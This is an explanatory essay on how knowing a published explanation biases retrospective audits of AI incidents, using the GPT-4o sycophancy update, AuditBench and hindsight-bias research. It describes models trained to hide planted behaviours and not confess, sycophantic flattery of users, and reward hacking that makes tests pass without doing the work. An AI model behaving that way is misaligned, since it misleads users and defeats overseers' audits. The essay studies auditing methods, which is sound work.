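# Hindsight and Blinding in Retrospective Audits of Public AI Model Incidents

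## What is a retrospective audit, and what does the auditor already know?

A retrospective audit is an investigation of a language model's behaviour that begins after an incident involving the model has become public. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers sometimes release a version that behaves in a way nobody intended. Users notice, and days or months later the developer or an outside investigator publishes an explanation of the cause. Researchers who develop methods for examining models have good reason to test them on these incidents, because something really did go wrong and somebody has explained why. But the researchers have usually read the published explanation before they start, so if their method finds the same cause, the success may be due to the method or to what they had already read.

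### The parts of an audit

In an audit, an auditor uses tools to examine a target model and reports a finding. A grader then decides whether the finding matches the accepted answer. The auditor and grader can each be a person or a language model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes one common arrangement, in which an auditor model runs the target through invented scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts.

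*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can identify a planted behaviour, meaning one that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers took 14 undesirable behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained each into a model by four different recipes, which gave 56 targets. They also trained the targets not to confess. The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that its target had a planted behaviour but not which one. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, and then submitted ten guesses. A grading model checked whether any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. Even with this generous scoring, the auditor succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when it could do nothing but chat with the target.

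The team then added tools one at a time. Some are ways of prompting. The auditor can write the first words of the target's answer and let it continue, or have a helper model produce many varied texts for the target to complete. Other tools read activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, and translate them into something a person can interpret. One target had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The auditor found it in 1 run of 16 by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features, because it could use labels about governance and regulation to decide where to probe. Tool uplift is the gain in success rate over the same auditor without the tool. Across all targets, the best prompting tool raised the success rate to 58.0%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points, while a tool that altered activations to make the target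 more honest lowered it to 22.3%.

A third kind of tool searches the training data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, worked on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released both the training data and the checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). They compared the checkpoints from before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Wherever the two checkpoints answered a prompt differently, they computed the difference between the activations for the two answers. They computed the same kind of difference for the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs, and looked for pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the change in behaviour. By grouping the matches, they found an unplanned behaviour in which the later checkpoint sometimes complied with a harmful request if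 the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. To check whether the matching pairs caused this, they changed them and retrained the model. Removing the pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping which answer was marked as better reduced it by 78%.

### Why researchers want real incidents

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an auditor should find, but planting leaves traces that can make the behaviour easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their target models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged diffusely from ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers plant a false fact by training a model on invented documents, an auditor can often recover it simply by asking the model whether it has any "surprising beliefs", because of quirks in how those documents present the fact.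 An auditing method that relies on such a quirk will score well in the laboratory but may be useless on a commercial chatbot.

Xiao and Aranguri make this case for studying behaviours that arose unplanned, but their own situation was unusually favourable because they had the data and could retrain the model. Most outsiders who study a public incident have neither advantage and must take the developer's word for the cause. Another problem, which Sheshadri and colleagues note, is that nobody can rerun an auditing game with the same human players once they have learned the answer. When an incident is famous, most potential players have already learned the answer from the news before anyone sets up a game.

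### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, as a stopgap, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short account on 29 April and the detailed one on 2 May.

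The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once combined. It gave the most detail about a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.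 It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The post describes no experiment in which engineers removed the ratings signal and retrained the model.

Developers can be much firmer about causes than this. A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for nerdiness gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI named a root cause for the goblins and showed the measurements that led to it, whereas its explanation of the sycophancy was a plausible mechanism, hedged at nearly every step.

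In the post of 2 May, OpenAI is also frank about what it knew before release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, "generally looked good", and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. "Looking back", the company wrote, the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". They may have been, but such impressions also tend to look more important to people who know what happened next, an effect that psychologists call hindsight bias.

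Within a week, Steven Adler, who had led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, also looked back at the incident in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them. The question is fair, and only an informed auditor, one who knows the published explanation from the start, would have thought to ask it that way.

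### Four things an auditor may know

An auditor may know some or all of four things about an incident: that it happened, which model it involved, what the behaviour was, and why it arose. Knowing each one makes a different part of the audit unnecessary.

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers did not even know there was an incident to find. They had good scores, satisfied trial users and a few colleagues with misgivings, so it was still plausible that nothing was wrong. An auditor who knows that an incident occurred can rule out that possibility. If the first hour turns up nothing, the auditor has reason to keep looking, and does not risk raising a false alarm about a healthy model.

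Knowing which model was involved lets the auditor compare it with other versions. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. An auditor who suspects the April update can give the same prompts to that version and the one before it, and look only at the differences. This requires identifying the version exactly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated an earlier test of GPT-5 through the same interface about two months later and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed. An audit that names only "GPT-4o", without the date or whether the auditor used ChatGPT or the programming interface, may identify the wrong version.

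The name of the behaviour is probably more useful to an auditor than either of these. An auditor who knows that the problem is sycophancy can write suitable prompts in minutes, such as presenting a bad business plan to see whether the model praises it. An auditor who doesn't know has to form a hypothesis from scattered oddities, and AuditBench suggests that auditors fail at this step. One model had a planted behaviour that made it steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. The auditor had summaries that explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but misread it as sycophancy. Another model wrote code that cheated on tests. The activation tool picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues say that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to generate the right one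 from a large space.

The last thing the auditor already knows is the cause. An auditor who has read about the thumbs-up signal knows which training stage to examine, which data to search and what a convincing result would look like, so much of the remaining work is confirming that cause.

A toy calculation shows how much prior knowledge narrows the auditor's search. Suppose the fault lies in one of GPT-4o's five updates, is one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, and has one of four possible causes: user feedback, memory, fresher data or the system prompt. That makes 5 × 14 × 4 = 280 possible findings, plus the possibility that nothing is wrong. Knowing that an incident happened rules out only that last possibility. Also knowing the version leaves 56 findings, adding the behaviour leaves four, and adding the cause leaves one. Real audits have no such list, and the number of candidate behaviours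 is far larger than 14, so knowing the behaviour narrows the search more than this calculation suggests.

Calling an auditor "blind" does not specify how much the auditor knows. A blind auditor does not know the published explanation but may know the model and the behaviour well. Success means different things depending on what the auditor knew at the start. The auditor in AuditBench knew that its target was hiding something, while the automated auditors in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) started with descriptions of the behaviour under study and the setting in which the target would work.

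### The answer key

The grader can check a finding about a planted behaviour against what the researchers did, but usually has only the published explanation for a real incident. The score for a real incident therefore measures agreement with that explanation. The GPT-4o case shows how unreliable such an explanation can be.

The earliest explanation was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the GPT-4o update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". On 29 April, Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the old and new prompts and picked out an instruction to match the user's "vibe". He later added that OpenAI had confirmed this phrase was not the cause. An auditor who blamed the phrase would have agreed with the public explanation on 29 April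 and contradicted it soon afterwards, though the quality of the audit had not changed.

OpenAI's explanation also changed. On 29 April, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI listed several possible contributors. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, again gave one cause. It reported that OpenAI's teams had found "the culprit" in the heavy weight they gave to exchanges that users liked. A finding that memory contributed would earn partial credit against the 2 May account and none against the other two.

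Their reporting also differs from OpenAI's account in places. The company had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it before the release. According to the reporters, the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, which a reward signal introduced in April cannot explain. An auditor who treats the March version as the healthy one will miss whatever the two versions share.

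Later research gives another reason for caution. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) likewise found sycophancy before post-training in most of the model lineages it covers, and later stages raised or lowered it. Neither study tested GPT-4o or accounts for a sudden jump between two versions a month apart, so OpenAI may well be right about the jump. But if an auditor traced much of GPT-4o's sycophancy to the example answers in its earlier training, a grader using the 2 May post would mark that finding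 wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the grader was right.

Suppose an auditor with full access to GPT-4o and a new tool for reading activations reports that a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings made the model sycophantic. The grader compares this with OpenAI's account and marks it correct. Anyone who had read that account could have reported the same thing without using the tool, so the grade doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

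## What does research on hindsight show about people who know the answer?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of it. Most of their subjects were students, who read short passages about wars, patients or experiments and estimated how things would turn out. None of them audited a language model. But people tend to answer such questions badly, and an auditor who already knows the explanation faces much the same question when wondering "would I have found this without it?"

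### Fischhoff's experiments

Much of the research goes back to a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their raiding tactics, and the older British commanders knew only war on the plains. Each student assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

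Students who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2% on average, compared with 33.8% among students who had read no ending. Students who had read that the Gurkas won put the Gurkas' chance at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events and several groups of students, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

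He also expressed the shift in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a British victory rose from 0.338/0.662 = 0.51 to 0.572/0.428 = 1.34, a factor of 2.6. The average factor over the 24 outcomes was 1.96, so reading an ending roughly doubled its odds. The factor tended to be larger for endings that had looked unlikely beforehand. That is a problem for retrospective audits, because researchers most want to study the incidents that surprised people.

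The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the importance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who knew no ending gave 4.28 to the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78 and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it 4.11. Knowing that GPT-4o had turned sycophantic may similarly have made the "vibe" instruction in its system prompt look like an obvious clue, though it was a false one.

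Fischhoff's next experiment tested whether students could disregard an ending they had read, since the earlier students might simply have believed it and adjusted their opinions. He gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than the group that read no ending, only slightly less than the 10.8 points for students who had not been told to do this. He then asked another 94 students to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that ending than students who had not.

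Suppose a researcher reads OpenAI's post, audits GPT-4o, and then reports that the method would have led to the thumbs-up signal even without the post. That researcher is attempting the task that these 80 students failed. The claim may be sincere and even correct, but it is poor evidence of what the method would have found.

Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memory of their own predictions. Early in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

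Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people combine an outcome with everything else they know as soon as they hear it, so they no longer have a separate, earlier opinion to consult. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome and so miss the points where events could have gone another way, just as someone solving a maze backwards misses the wrong turnings. An informed auditor who starts from the reward signal and works back to the prompts that reveal it will meet few of the dead ends that a blind auditor would have to explore.

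### Reading a result that somebody else found

Far more people will read an audit than carry one out. The experiment closest to those readers' situation is one that Paul Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. All the participants read how certain scientific studies had been set up. Some also saw the results, while the others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who had seen the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to give the same result.

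A reader of an audit report usually learns the method and the finding together and, if the incident is famous, has already known the explanation for months. On this evidence, such a reader will find the result less surprising than the method alone would justify, and will be too confident that another team would reach the same result. This overconfidence is harmful because the reader most needs to judge whether another team could repeat the finding without knowing the answer.

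A published explanation also tells readers why something happened, which may add to the effect. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong had people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Each person saw either a study's real result or the opposite one, with or without an explanation. Results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. In an earlier experiment, Anderson and colleagues had people explain data suggesting that risk-takers make better, or worse, firefighters. Participants kept their conclusion even after the researchers told them the data were fake. If explanations of AI incidents work the same way, one that has been withdrawn may still influence what auditors look for.

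When Munnich's team ran their own preregistered tests, however, they found little of either effect. They gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, with no result, the result, or the result and an explanation. Knowing the result made no significant difference to how likely the online workers thought it was to replicate, and it made a difference among the students for only one of the four studies. Before giving these ratings, every participant had to explain how the study could have come out differently. The researchers speculate that this exercise removed the bias. It may have, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

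### How strong the effect is

Psychologists usually report the strength of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If d is 0.40 and the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher rating than someone who doesn't in about 61% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference.

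Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated both classic experiments with many more participants. They found an average d of 0.60 with 890 people in Fischhoff's test of whether people can answer as if they did not know, and 0.40 with 608 people in the 1977 experiment on scientific results. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found averages below 0.40. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, and Guilbault and colleagues (2004) reported an average d of 0.39 over 95 studies.

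FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of the 1975 paper. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other, by Pinto (2024), also looked at symptoms of depression, so the two may belong to one project and count for less than two independent failures.

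There is also doubt about whether hindsight bias affects how researchers see their own work. Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. If hindsight were distorting the answers, scientists who had recorded their predictions in advance should have answered differently from those who hadn't, but the correlation between recording predictions and finding the results expected was −0.01. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Blank's team concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

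Expertise may not protect auditors from hindsight bias. In one study of physicians, it helped only where the answer was fairly easy to guess. Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the case of a bartender with painful, swollen joints and asked them to divide 100% among four diagnoses. Some first read a sentence naming one of the four as the correct diagnosis. The sentence had no clear effect when it named either of the two diagnoses that uninformed physicians already favoured, at 44% and 29%. When it named one of the two they thought unlikely, physicians who had read it gave that diagnosis two to three times the probability that uninformed physicians did.

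Together, the experiments suggest that hindsight bias is moderate on average and absent in some settings, so auditors who know the outcome are not necessarily badly affected. When the bias does occur, it pushes people towards the known answer. Averaging the judgements of ten informed reviewers would therefore reduce their random errors but would not remove the bias.

### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

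Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. In an audit, it would lead a reviewer to conclude from the testers' misgivings about GPT-4o that anybody could have foreseen the sycophancy. But testers may have had similar misgivings about many harmless updates that nobody went back to examine.

Outcome bias affects judgements of how good a decision was. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments in which people judged medical and financial decisions. People rated decisions more favourably when they had turned out well, even though participants who were asked said outcomes should not count. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and again found the bias. In a business example, a company must choose between a product with a 50% chance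 of success and one with a 60% chance, either of which would earn the same profit if it succeeded. The company picks the one more likely to succeed, but it fails. Managers who rated this choice from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right) gave it an average of only 4.4.

Suppose two teams audit a model by the same procedure, sending it 200 varied prompts and following up the ten strangest answers. One team's prompts happen to include a bad business plan, which the model praises, so the team reports sycophancy. The other team has no such prompt and reports nothing. A reviewer who decides that the first team had the better method is showing outcome bias, because the teams differed only in luck. The severity of an incident may also bias such judgements. Physicians who reviewed other doctors' work judged the care less appropriate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

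In 1989, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used the name "curse of knowledge" for the failure of well-informed people to reproduce the judgements of others who know less. In their experiments, participants could not ignore what they knew even when doing so would have been profitable. Trading with one another in a market cut the error by about half. The effect also occurs with sound. Just after hearing a word clearly, people overestimate how many others could recognise a muffled recording of it.

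This error matters most when an informed researcher designs a test for a blind auditor. The researcher might write "look at how the model responds when users share their plans", which points the auditor at sycophancy but seems neutral to the researcher, who already knows the answer. The researcher may also allow too little time, having forgotten how many other things could be wrong with a chatbot.

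### Accounts written after the event

Hindsight affects written accounts as well as opinions. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, whose revision histories preserve what contributors wrote before and after an event. For instance, an article about a power station may mention its weak points only in passing before an accident, then present them afterwards so that the accident seems to follow from them. The later version can be biased in which facts the writers select and how they connect them, even if every sentence is true.

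Psychologists looked for hindsight bias in 40 real Wikipedia articles, then ran three preregistered experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles themselves. They examined three possible influences on the bias: how strongly an event makes people want to make sense of it, how much verifiable information about its causes is available, and what rules the publication sets for its content. Each could apply to an AI incident. When a chatbot flatters millions of people, the public strongly wants an explanation. Outsiders can verify almost nothing about the chatbot's training. And a company's blog has no rule like Wikipedia's against publishing one's own unverified interpretation.

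OpenAI's post of 2 May is an account of this kind. It presents the testers' unease, the absence of any test for sycophancy and the new thumbs-up signal in an order that makes them read like a chain of events leading to the failure. Before the release, these facts were mixed in with many others that the post had no reason to mention, such as testers' comments about things that turned out fine. The explanation may still be true, but a grader who uses the post as an answer key also accepts its choice of which facts to include.

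A grader can reduce the problem by separating what people wrote before the incident from what they wrote after it. The outcome could not have shaped release notes, test results or internal messages from before 24 April 2025. If a cause appears only in later accounts, the grader should treat agreement with it as weaker evidence than agreement with a record made at the time. For most incidents, outsiders can see only the later accounts.

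### Is the shift just learning?

One can object that much of this is ordinary good sense, because when something happens, that is evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff himself gives the example of a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. Before the fifth war, the judge would reasonably put the Gurkas' chances at 50%. If they win, they have won three of five, and the judge can reasonably move to 60%. The judge may also learn more about which facts matter, for instance that the climate hurt the British more than anyone had thought.

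More recent work supports the connection with learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a test in which 300 people estimated the sugar content of various foods, learned some of the true values, tried to recall their original estimates, and then estimated the sugar in new foods. The estimates they recalled had shifted towards the true values, which is hindsight bias, but their estimates for the new foods also improved. Groß and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on the populations of countries. On this view, hindsight bias is a side effect of people updating their beliefs quickly without retaining the old ones.

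Fischhoff's later experiments answer the objection by asking people what they would have thought, or what others did think, without knowing the outcome. Learning about wars in Nepal does not raise the correct answer to either question. The false endings in his first experiment do not answer the objection, because the students had no reason to doubt them and could sensibly learn from them. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to a later republication of the paper, Fischhoff writes that he designed his tasks to separate the bias from the genuine learning that comes with knowing what happened.

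An informed auditor can make the same distinction. After reading OpenAI's account, the auditor is right to think it more likely that user feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic, and should use the account when trying to repair the model. But an auditing method works only if it would find the cause for someone who had not read the account, so what the auditor learned from it is not evidence that the method works.

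### What people can do on their own

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on the 1975 paper and the work that followed, concludes that the simplest remedy, warning people about the bias, has no discernible effect. In early experiments, Fischhoff tried urging people to think harder and telling them about the bias and how to avoid it, but neither had an appreciable effect. If an audit report says that the auditors knew the published explanation and tried to set it aside, readers can discount the finding, but there is little reason to think that trying helped.

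Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. When Slovic and Fischhoff had readers explain how a study might have produced the opposite result, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias more, in medical diagnosis, by having people give reasons why each possible diagnosis might be correct.

Thinking of more reasons for an alternative outcome does not always reduce hindsight bias. In 2002, Sanna and colleagues returned to the war in Nepal and asked people for thoughts about an outcome that had not occurred. As Munnich and colleagues recount, people who had to produce two thoughts came to see the alternative as more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely. Two thoughts come to mind easily, but people struggle by the eighth or ninth and take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative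 was never plausible. Hirt and colleagues found something similar with basketball. Imagining that a different strong team had won reduced the bias more than imagining that a weak team had won, but only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

This suggests that an informed auditor should write down two plausible rivals to the published explanation before looking at the model. For GPT-4o, these might be the example answers from an earlier stage of training and the memory of past conversations. The auditor would note what evidence to expect if each rival were true, and look for it as seriously as for evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. A form that requires ten rival causes could easily leave the auditor more convinced of the published one than before.

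Nobody has tested this exercise on people who audit language models. In the experiments, it changed only how likely people thought an outcome had been. An auditor who has considered two rival explanations still knows that OpenAI blamed the thumbs-up signal and which prompts are likely to make the model misbehave.

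## How does knowing the explanation raise an audit's score, and by how much?

An auditor who knows the published explanation can use it at every stage of an audit, from picking the first prompt to deciding whether the result is worth publishing. Some of this help leads to true findings that a blind auditor would have missed, and some leads to findings that look true only because the auditor expected them. Nobody has measured the total effect in an audit of a real incident, but experiments on related tasks suggest how big some parts of it can be.

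### Choosing where to look

A chatbot will respond to almost any text, so an auditor can examine only a tiny share of its behaviour. Knowing that GPT-4o flattered its users narrows the choice of what to examine.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater and colleagues measured how much background material helps an auditor that already knows which behaviour to look for. They used Petri, a program for running audits in invented scenarios, and judge models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, usually 20 times per condition. One behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant making a software project's checks report success without doing the work. In one condition, the auditor also received the abstract of a paper about a benchmark for this kind of cheating and could read transcripts of the target's attempts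 at the benchmark.

With this material, the average reward-hacking score rose in all four pairings, from 1.7 to 4.8, from 1.7 to 6.1, from 3.9 to 7.0 and from 4.8 to 9.1. The transcripts seem to have contributed little, since most of the rise remained when the researchers supplied only the abstract. The abstract describes how to tempt the agent, by giving it a task whose written instructions contradict its tests so that it can pass only by cheating. An auditor that has read this can set up such a task in its first scenario. Published explanations of incidents often contain similar directions. For example, OpenAI's account of GPT-4o mentions that the model validated doubts and fuelled anger, and an auditor could easily turn either behaviour into a prompt.

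However, the effect disappeared when the team used another group's descriptions of reward hacking. Sycophancy scores also rose in all four pairings, but by only 0.05 points in one of them, and the overall change was small enough to be due to chance. When Grok audited Grok, giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. Every auditor in *Audit tools of the trade* knew the target behaviour from the start, so the experiment shows how much a recipe helps auditors who already know what to look for. It doesn't compare informed auditors with blind ones.

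A medical experiment shows how hard it is to pick the right evidence before seeing any of it. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had a language model work through 181 patient cases in two ways. In the forward version, it read the patient's initial complaint and then asked for one more fact at a time. In the backward version, it saw every fact in the case file except the diagnosis and ranked them by usefulness. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from either the facts the forward search collected or those at the top of the ranked list. After three requests, the forward search led to the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for the three top-ranked facts.

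Part of this gap came from wasted requests. About a quarter were for a fact the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the file, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling cut the ranked list to the same number of facts, the list's success rate fell to 63.0%, still almost twice that of the forward search. The forward search mostly requested the wrong facts. In 64.6% of cases, six requests missed the fact that the model ranked first once it could see the whole file. Letting the model choose from a menu of available tests made no difference.

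These figures probably overstate the gap for an ordinary set of cases, because Ling kept only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete file. For the same reason, the model that ranked the facts could probably work out the diagnosis, even though nobody gave it the answer. The paper also identifies the tested model as GPT-5.5 in the main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix. Still, an audit report resembles the ranked list, because someone has already done the hard part of finding the relevant conversations among all the others. If the report shows three conversations in which GPT-4o praises terrible ideas, any reader can see the problem, just as the model could make a diagnosis from three good facts.

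### Choosing the tool and its settings

Most auditing tools have settings that someone must choose. In AuditBench, the benchmark of planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 target models. To compare versions of a tool, they gave a language model a description of the planted behaviour and had it judge whether each of the tool's outputs was strong evidence of that behaviour. For the tools that push a model's activations in a chosen direction, they tried nine strengths from 0 to 2 and picked those that produced plenty of evidence while keeping the text coherent.

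The auditor itself was blind, but knowledge of the answer still influenced the audit because it had shaped the auditor's tool. For example, the auditor used labelled features to find a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of the 12 development models, and the team had used those same 12 models to set the filter for which features the tool displays. This is a sensible way to build a tool, and it might have worked as well on a model that wasn't used in its development, but this example can't show that it would.

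It is difficult to say how much this tuning raised the scores. All 12 development models had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. Among models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, the tools that work on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models with the milder training, but lowered it by 3.5 points for models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the difference to how the targets were trained. They may be right, but settings that suited only the development models would produce the same pattern. The team also tuned the tool that steers a model towards honesty while knowing the answers, and it still made the auditor worse overall.

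Researchers who study a public incident usually tune their tools less formally. Suppose a researcher examines GPT-4o's activations at one layer and sees nothing about flattery, then tries another layer and sees a feature labelled "excessive praise". The second layer will look like the right one to this researcher, though a blind researcher would have had no reason to prefer it, and the paper will describe it as the layer the method uses.

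Some tools need a guess at the answer before they can run. TCAV measures how much an image classifier's decision depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example pictures. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested TCAV on classifiers deliberately trained to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. One classifier estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays and had learned to associate a hospital tag with one age group. When the researchers gave TCAV pictures of the tag, it detected the dependence. When they gave it only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the flawed classifier from a sound one, so a user who never thought of the tag would get no warning.

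### Deciding when to stop

All chatbots have oddities, so a blind auditor who catches GPT-4o inventing a citation might reasonably report that and stop. An informed auditor knows that the news was about flattery and keeps looking. Once they find it, they can stop, perhaps before checking whether the previous version of the model flattered people just as much.

Suppose a one-hour session has a 10% chance of turning up evidence of the known cause. An auditor who is willing to run up to five sessions will succeed 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. If the report describes only the final session, readers will think the method takes an hour and works much more than 10% of the time.

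Sheshadri and colleagues prevented this by giving every run the same fixed budget. Their results also show how a lead changes the way an auditor uses its budget. In one condition, the auditor could read summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target. Auditors that read them probed the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of the auditors that read them used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped with one planted behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, and successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. For another, a strong concern for animal welfare, they distracted the auditor, and successes fell from 60 to 37. Across all the targets, the auditor did slightly worse with the summaries.

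A published explanation is also a lead, and an informed auditor can follow it with little risk to their score because the grader will judge the result against the same explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the auditor may follow it to a wrong conclusion about the model and still earn full marks.

### Reading an ambiguous output

Auditing tools often output a list of suggestive words. Suppose a tool displays 20 features of a model's activity, each with a short label, and each label has a 5% chance of seeming to fit the known answer by accident. The chance that none of the 20 seems to fit is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one label will seem to fit in about 64% of audits, even if the tool has revealed nothing about the cause.

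The calculation assumes that the labels are independent. Related features tend to appear together, which would make the figure somewhat lower. But 20 labels is a small number for tools of this kind. In one experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a tool could return 15 labelled features at each of 32 points in a text, and the model using it could call it five times, for up to 2,400 labels. A 5% rate of accidental matches is also plausible for GPT-4o. An auditor looking for the cause of its sycophancy could find labels such as "encouragement", "agreement", "customer service" or "star ratings" significant. For the chance of any accidental match among 20 labels to be only 5%, the chance for each label would have to be about 0.26%.

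A blind auditor sees the same 20 labels but has no reason to pick "encouragement" over "recipe instructions", and may well choose the wrong one, which would lower the score. The informed auditor will choose the label that matches the published explanation, and readers of the report can't tell whether that choice came from the tool's output or from the auditor's knowledge of the explanation.

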